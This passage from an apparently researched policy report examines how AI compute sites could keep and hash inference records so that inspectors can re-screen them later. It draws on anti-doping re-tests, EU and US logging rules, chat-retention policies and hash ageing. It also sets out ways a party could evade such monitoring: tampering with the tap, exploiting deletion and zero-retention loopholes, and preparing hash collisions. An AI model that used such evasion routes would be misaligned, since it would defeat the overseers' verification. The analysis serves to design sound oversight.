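The Moscow laboratory also kept a database of its samples and results, and a whistleblower gave WADA a copy of the 2015 version. When WADA obtained the data from the laboratory itself in 2019, it found deliberate changes and deletions, according to the Athletics Integrity Unit's *Howman LIMS Cases a Milestone for Integrity in Sport*. SwimSwam's *Seven Russian Aquatic Athletes Among More than 300 Sanctioned* reports that WADA's investigators then recovered much of the deleted or altered material.

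The Star's *Russian doping investigation hits milestone with over 300 sanctions, says WADA* (2026) reports that the data and samples had led to 302 sanctions against 291 athletes in 22 sports by April 2026. That is over four times the number of violations from the London re-tests. In many of these cases, the laboratory had detected the drugs at the time and hidden the results, so better testing methods were not needed. The rowers' case also relied on this database.

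The whistleblower's copy happened to let WADA detect changes to the laboratory's database, which is what a commitment is designed to do. If the laboratory had sent WADA a hash of the database every night, WADA could have detected the changes without a whistleblower. It would still have needed a copy of the data to recover the deleted records.

### How AI records differ

An athlete can't alter a urine sample after sealing it and can't stop the body from producing metabolites. An AI company's own software writes most of its logs, so the company can falsify them from the start. Cankaya's taps are meant to make AI records more like urine samples by capturing traffic that the company can't avoid producing. But under a treaty, the taps would sit in a building controlled by the state under inspection, as the sample bottles did in Sochi. The verifier would hold hashes of the data elsewhere, so the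 state couldn't replace the data later undetected, but it could still interfere with the tap itself.

In anti-doping, the presence of a banned substance in a sample can itself be a violation, so the laboratory doesn't have to establish why the athlete took it. An inspector looking for fraud or disguised capabilities research has to judge what a computing job was for, and newer methods may never settle that. The Olympic results therefore support re-screening for measurable violations, such as hidden training, more than re-screening to determine a workload's purpose.

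Re-tests apply the banned list that was in force at the time of the act. ITA tested London samples for the substances prohibited in 2012, and the steroids it found in the Rio samples were on the 2016 list. New methods therefore do not create new offences. AI rules are newer than doping rules and will probably change more often.

Discovering a violation late is usually less useful in AI than in sport, because the violation is harder to undo. Sports officials can correct a ranking and reassign the medals years later. A regulator could order a company to delete a forbidden model, but could not be sure of finding every copy. The developers would also remember what they had learned from training it, and other models might already have been trained on its answers.

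**Using up the sample.** Every test consumes some urine. The IOC said in 2017 that it preferred to keep most samples until close to the time limit, unless a promising new test or a tip justified using them sooner. Waiting gives chemists more time to improve their tests but delays penalties. Reading a digital record doesn't use it up, so inspectors could screen it early and again with each new version of the software. But each check may reveal some of what the prover wants to keep secret, which is why Rowstron limits the number of questions about a private file.

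## Rules, costs and risks of keeping AI records for years

Anti-doping officials can re-test an athlete's sample for ten years. The nearest equivalent in AI law, the European Union's AI Act, requires technical documents to be kept for ten years but logs, the automatic records of what a system did, for a minimum of only six months.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The logging duty applies to systems the Act classifies as high-risk. Many of these are used in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). They must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help people spot risks and monitor how the system performs in use.

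The Act mostly leaves open what logs must contain, except for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by comparing camera footage with a database of faces. Logs for these systems must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, any input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result.

The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the AI Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the retention periods. The provider of a high-risk AI system and the organisation using it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that minimum. The provider must also keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, but this describes the system and its quality controls,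 not what it did on a particular day.

None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. It did not change the retention periods. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the duties unless its design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

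### What a later inspector could do with these logs

Suppose a police force searches camera footage for a suspect in 2028, and inspectors obtain better face-recognition software a few months later. The inspectors could recheck the old system's matches and find people it had wrongly identified, but they might be unable to look for people it had missed, because the minimum log includes the input only when a search led to a match.

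The logs would also be of little use for the violations that concern Cankaya. They cover the operation of high-risk systems, so they would not show a secret training run and would usually not cover a general chatbot that helped a fraudster.

A company may also be allowed to delete its logs years before the deadline for fining it. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules for some systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can fine a company up to five years after an infringement, or after a continuing infringement ends. A violation in January 2028 would therefore remain punishable until January 2033, but the company might lawfully delete the log in July 2028. The AI Office can order a company to keep any data the Office considers necessary, but this helps only if the order arrives before the deletion.

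Organisations may also be unable to use the records they keep. In The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, Kostakis Bouzoukas proposes that organisations regularly reconstruct one recent decision from their records within a set time, such as 72 hours. The resulting file would need the input, the output, the action taken and any human edits, each with a timestamp. It would also need the model version and settings in force, the sources of the main inputs, and the person responsible for review.

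Bouzoukas has recent cases in mind. A drill for re-screening would reveal more if it used a case from three years ago, because problems such as lost passwords, discontinued software and departed staff take time to appear.

### American rules on incidents and network logs

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers large developers of the most advanced models. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would also have made developers keep records of safety tests for as long as they deployed a model, plus five years. Lawmakers later agreed to bring the law closer to California's SB 53. Neither version was designed to preserve records of ordinary workloads. Inspectors could use an incident report to decide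 where to look in an archive of those records, but a separate rule would have to require the archive.

Federal agencies have more experience keeping raw records. PolicyRisk's *OMB Memo M-21-31* reports that after the SolarWinds hack, in which intruders spent months inside federal networks, investigators found that many agencies had too few logs to show what had happened. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) responded in 2021 with memo M-21-31, which required agencies to keep most logs for 30 months, the first 12 in readily searchable form. At the top tier, agencies also had to keep a full copy of their network traffic, but only for 72 hours.

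Keeping traffic for 72 hours is the closest American precedent for Cankaya's principle of capturing everything. It would help investigate an alarm from yesterday, but most of the traffic from a months-long intrusion would already be gone.

In May 2026, OMB replaced the memo with M-26-14. Agencies must now keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for twelve, according to PubKGroup, a news service for government contractors. The change from 30 months to 12 is a 60% cut, which matches the estimate in GuidePoint Security's *OMB M-26-14*. The security company adds that agencies must now show they can answer important investigative questions, not just collect certain types of log. OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) requires agencies to give logs and other relevant data to the federal cybersecurity agency after a known or suspected break-in.

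According to the new memo, the old requirements caused "retention of vast quantities of logging data without clear utility" (quoted in Security Boulevard's *Knowing What You Know*, 2026). This criticism is serious for retroactive screening, because much of an old record's value comes from uses that nobody can identify when storing it. CyberScoop (2026) reported that at least one analyst feared harmful results from the change in requirements.

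### How long AI companies keep conversations

AI companies decide how long to keep most conversations. The table gives the main retention periods from policies that three companies published in 2025. An API is the interface through which other companies' software uses a model.

| Service | Usual period for prompts and answers | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Up to 30 days | Not stored for approved customers with zero data retention |
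| Anthropic's Claude, for consumers | Five years if the user allows training on the chats, otherwise 30 days | Up to two years for chats flagged as breaking the rules |
| Google's Gemini app | 18 months, which users can change to 3 or 36 | Up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen |

Claude users decide whether Anthropic may train on their chats, and that choice determines whether most of those chats are kept for a month or for years. A fraudster could therefore avoid long retention of most chats by refusing. Anthropic's policy on flagged chats also limits re-screening, because the company keeps the text for up to two years but the safety classifier's scores for up to seven. In the fifth year, inspectors could still see that an old classifier had flagged a chat as suspicious, but they could not run a new classifier on it because the text would be gone.

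Zero-retention contracts conflict with Cankaya's design because a prover that could not produce the text behind a hash would fail the challenge. Hospitals, banks and law firms have good reasons to want these contracts, but exempting them would give evaders an obvious loophole. Customers could store the text themselves instead of leaving it with the AI company, but a dishonest customer could then claim to have lost it when it was requested. An agreement would probably have to end zero-retention contracts at monitored sites or replace them with a short retention period and strict limits on access.

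### Volume and cost

Cankaya's example site has 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. When a chatbot sends its answer one token at a time, the formatting around each token brings it to about 200 bytes:

200,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes × 86,400 seconds = 6.9 petabytes a day

This agrees with an estimate by Cankaya and colleagues that a site half the size would send out about 1,260 petabytes (1.26 million terabytes) a year. They put the price of a 28-terabyte hard drive at about €500 in early 2026, so storing a year's traffic from the smaller site would take 45,000 drives costing €22.5 million. The larger site would need 90,000 drives costing €45 million.

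Almost all of that is formatting. The token itself fits in three bytes, which can represent 16.7 million values, and a model's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens. Storing only the output tokens would take about 104 terabytes a day.

That figure leaves out the users' prompts. Cankaya and colleagues could ignore them because formatted output takes up far more space, even on their pessimistic assumption that prompts contain 20 times as many tokens as answers. Without the formatting, prompts become the largest part of the archive. The table includes them, also at three bytes per token, and uses the same drive price.

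| What the prover keeps | Per day | Drives for one year of records | Drives for ten years of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with all their formatting | 6.9 petabytes | €45 million | €450 million |
| Tokens of answers and prompts | 2.2 petabytes | €14 million | €142 million |
| Tokens of answers only | 0.1 petabytes | €0.7 million | €7 million |

At €25,000 each, the site's chips would cost €5 billion. One year of fully formatted records would cost 0.9% of that, within Cankaya's ideal limit of 1%. Ten years would cost 9%, excluding servers, electricity, replacement drives and a second copy. The records in the middle row would cost just under 3% over ten years.

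These estimates for inference are high because they assume that every chip runs at full speed all year and that nobody compresses the data. Chats compress well because the earlier messages in a long conversation are usually sent again with each new one. However, newer chips produce more tokens than the ones in the estimate, which would increase the volume. Traffic between chips during training would need a separate and much larger budget.

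A prover that drops the formatting must still be able to rebuild every byte of the traffic, including identification numbers and times, because the tap hashes the traffic exactly as it left the building. It can do this from a template as long as it stores the parts that vary.

The verifier has to store the hashes. If the tap hashed every packet separately, a year of hashes from the larger site would take 400 petabytes, about ten times as much as the output tokens. Hashing 100 packets together would reduce this to 4 petabytes, but an inspector who wanted one short answer might then have to open other customers' answers as well.

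Storing inference records is therefore affordable. The stronger argument against keeping them for years is the risk to the people whose words they contain.

### The case for deleting records

Two principles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bear directly on re-screening. Storage limitation allows an organisation to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires. Purpose limitation requires the organisation to state a specific purpose when it collects the data and bars it from later using the data in an incompatible way. Keeping everybody's chats in case future software finds something in them fits badly with both principles. The amended AI Act leaves the GDPR in force and adds its own deletion rule, under which companies that process sensitive data to look for bias must delete the data once they have corrected the bias.

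A new law could make retention compulsory, but European judges have struck down such a law before. The Data Retention Directive of 2006 made telephone and internet companies keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice annulled it, partly because it covered everyone, including people with no connection to serious crime. The judges thought it could make people feel that their private lives were under "constant surveillance". The directive did not cover the content of messages, and content is what Cankaya most wants to keep. Later rulings allow broad retention for a limited time in response to a serious threat to national security. A treaty archive might therefore be lawful, but its defenders would have to justify each renewal.

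Security specialists object that stored records can be stolen. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats. A ten-year archive would give thieves far more to take. Encryption would protect the archive only as long as the keys stayed secret and the encryption remained strong.

Cankaya's design is mainly meant to keep the prover's secrets from the verifier, and it does much less to protect users from the prover. If the prover is a government, requiring its companies to keep every conversation for years would also give it a searchable history of what its citizens had asked, even if the data stayed on site.

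### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

A copyright lawsuit has already tested some of these arguments. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted. The news organisations suing OpenAI wanted to know whether ChatGPT had reproduced their articles, and they argued that people who used it to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats.

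OpenAI replied that the demand "fundamentally conflicts with the privacy commitments we have made to our users". One user tried to join the case and compared the order to a nationwide mass surveillance programme. Wang rejected the comparison because the order only required a private company to keep certain data for the limited purposes of the lawsuit.

The order excluded ChatGPT's business and education versions and API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep much of what it had already saved. In November, Wang ordered the company to give the news organisations 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

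Wang was right that preserving data is different from reading it. But the 20 million chats dated from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order, and OpenAI had kept them for its own reasons. Any large archive can become evidence in a dispute unrelated to its purpose. The AI Office may use information it collects with its new powers only for the purposes of the AI Act, but this would not stop a court from demanding the same data from the company. A treaty would need national laws to protect its archive from police, litigants and intelligence agencies, and citizens would have to trust their government to obey those laws.

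### Keeping less without losing the evidence

Cankaya's design uses on-site storage, minimal verdicts and random samples to limit what the verifier learns. These safeguards don't reduce the archive, because the prover cannot know which hash the verifier will choose and so has to keep the data behind every hash.

The parties could make the archive smaller by drawing the long-term sample early. The prover would keep every record for a month, and the verifier would then choose one in a thousand at random for the prover to store for ten years. The prover could delete the rest. As in any audit, the verifier would choose only after receiving the hashes.

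At the example site, this would still preserve 17 million of the 17 billion daily requests, thousands of times the 3,000 that inspectors might check. Even with full formatting, each year's sample would fit on about €45,000 worth of drives.

The record of a single grave violation would have only a one in a thousand chance of being kept in this random sample. The sample would also break up patterns, since only about 40 of a fraudster's 40,000 messages would remain. Choosing whole accounts at random would preserve more context for those selected but intrude more on their owners' privacy. In addition to the sample, the prover could keep all records that an inspector agent had flagged.

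Deletion requests need similar care. If users could erase any record at any time, a prover could blame any missing file on a customer's request. The GDPR lets organisations refuse erasure when the law requires them to keep the data. A milder rule would hold each request until after the monthly draw, then delete the requested records that the verifier had not chosen.

### How commitments age

An archive that lasts ten years also needs hashes that last. A hash can fail in three ways, and they affect old records differently.

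- **Collisions.** Somebody finds two files with the same hash. A prover could then commit to both at once and later produce the innocent one. It would need to know the method on the day it made the commitment, so a method first discovered in 2032 cannot corrupt a record from 2026.
- **Replacement files.** Somebody finds a new file that matches an existing hash. This would let a prover swap an old record years later. It is much harder than finding a collision, and there is still no practical way to do it even for MD5, a hash formula that researchers broke in 2004 by finding collisions.
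- **Guessing.** The verifier tries likely texts until one gives the right hash, which reveals the record.

Cankaya and colleagues calculated how much text each hash must cover to resist guessing. If each hash covered a single token in a predictable format, the verifier could read everything with a table of only about 200,000 entries. One specialised chip running at the speed of Bitcoin-mining hardware for a month could recover ordinary text of fewer than about seven tokens. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or hashing many packets together.

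The verifier keeps the hashes for years, however, so a month of guessing is too short a test. By the same formula, a thousand such chips working for ten years could guess between eight and nine tokens. Ten tokens would still be safe, but by a smaller margin. Timestamps and ID numbers in the formatting would make guessing harder, so a prover that removes them to save storage should hash longer stretches of text.

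Archivists deal with ageing hashes by renewing them. *Evidence Record Syntax* (2007), a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes how to do this for documents that must remain credible for decades. Before the old hash algorithm becomes unsafe, the archive hashes every document again with a new one, combines the result with the old proof and has the package time-stamped. The time-stamped package shows that the document existed in that form while the old hash was still reliable. If the archive waits too long, it might hash a forgery instead of the original document.

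To renew the hashes of AI records, the prover would feed the archive through the auditing environment, which would check each record against its old hash and send the verifier a new one. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that twelve hashing circuits, using about an eighth of one programmable chip that costs roughly $4,000, could process about 51 gigabytes a second. Sixteen such sets of circuits could renew ten years of fully formatted records from the example site in about a year. Reading hundreds of thousands of drives and moving their contents securely would probably be harder than the hashing.

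Renewal protects the records against replacement, but it doesn't stop the verifier from guessing their contents and checking the guesses against the old hashes, which it already has and can't be made to erase.

### Weaknesses found by AI in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* does not name the algorithms or disclose the methods. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and say the findings do not extend to the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

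The statement gives no reason to think that stored AI records have lost their protection. Internet security depends on several kinds of cryptography, including hashes, digital signatures and methods for agreeing on secret keys, and the companies have not disclosed which kind is affected. Some indirect evidence suggests that SHA-256 is safe. SLH-DSA, one of the newer standards, builds signatures entirely from hash functions, including SHA-256 in some versions, so a general break of SHA-256 would be hard to reconcile with the statement. This is weaker evidence that SHA-256 collisions remain hard to find, because SLH-DSA's designers deliberately avoided relying on that property.

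A weakness in signatures would do limited damage to Cankaya's commitments. The taps sign the hashes, but both parties also store the hashes, so a forged signature would not change the verifier's own copy. A weakness in key agreement could be worse for privacy, because a thief who had recorded encrypted traffic years earlier might then be able to read it. Renewing the hashes would not protect the users whose traffic was recorded.

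The announcement does make it riskier to assume that a weakness will become public long before anyone can exploit it. Researchers published a theoretical attack on SHA-1, an older hash formula, in 2005 and produced the first actual collision in 2017, which gave archives twelve years to switch. AI could shorten that interval, and a government or company might keep its discovery secret. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government before they told the public. If a similar discovery concerned hashes used under a treaty between the United States and China, one party could learn of it first and begin preparing pairs of files with the same hash. To guard against this, the taps could hash all traffic from the first day with two formulas of different design, such as SHA-256 and SHA-3. A cheater would then need a pair of files that matched under both.
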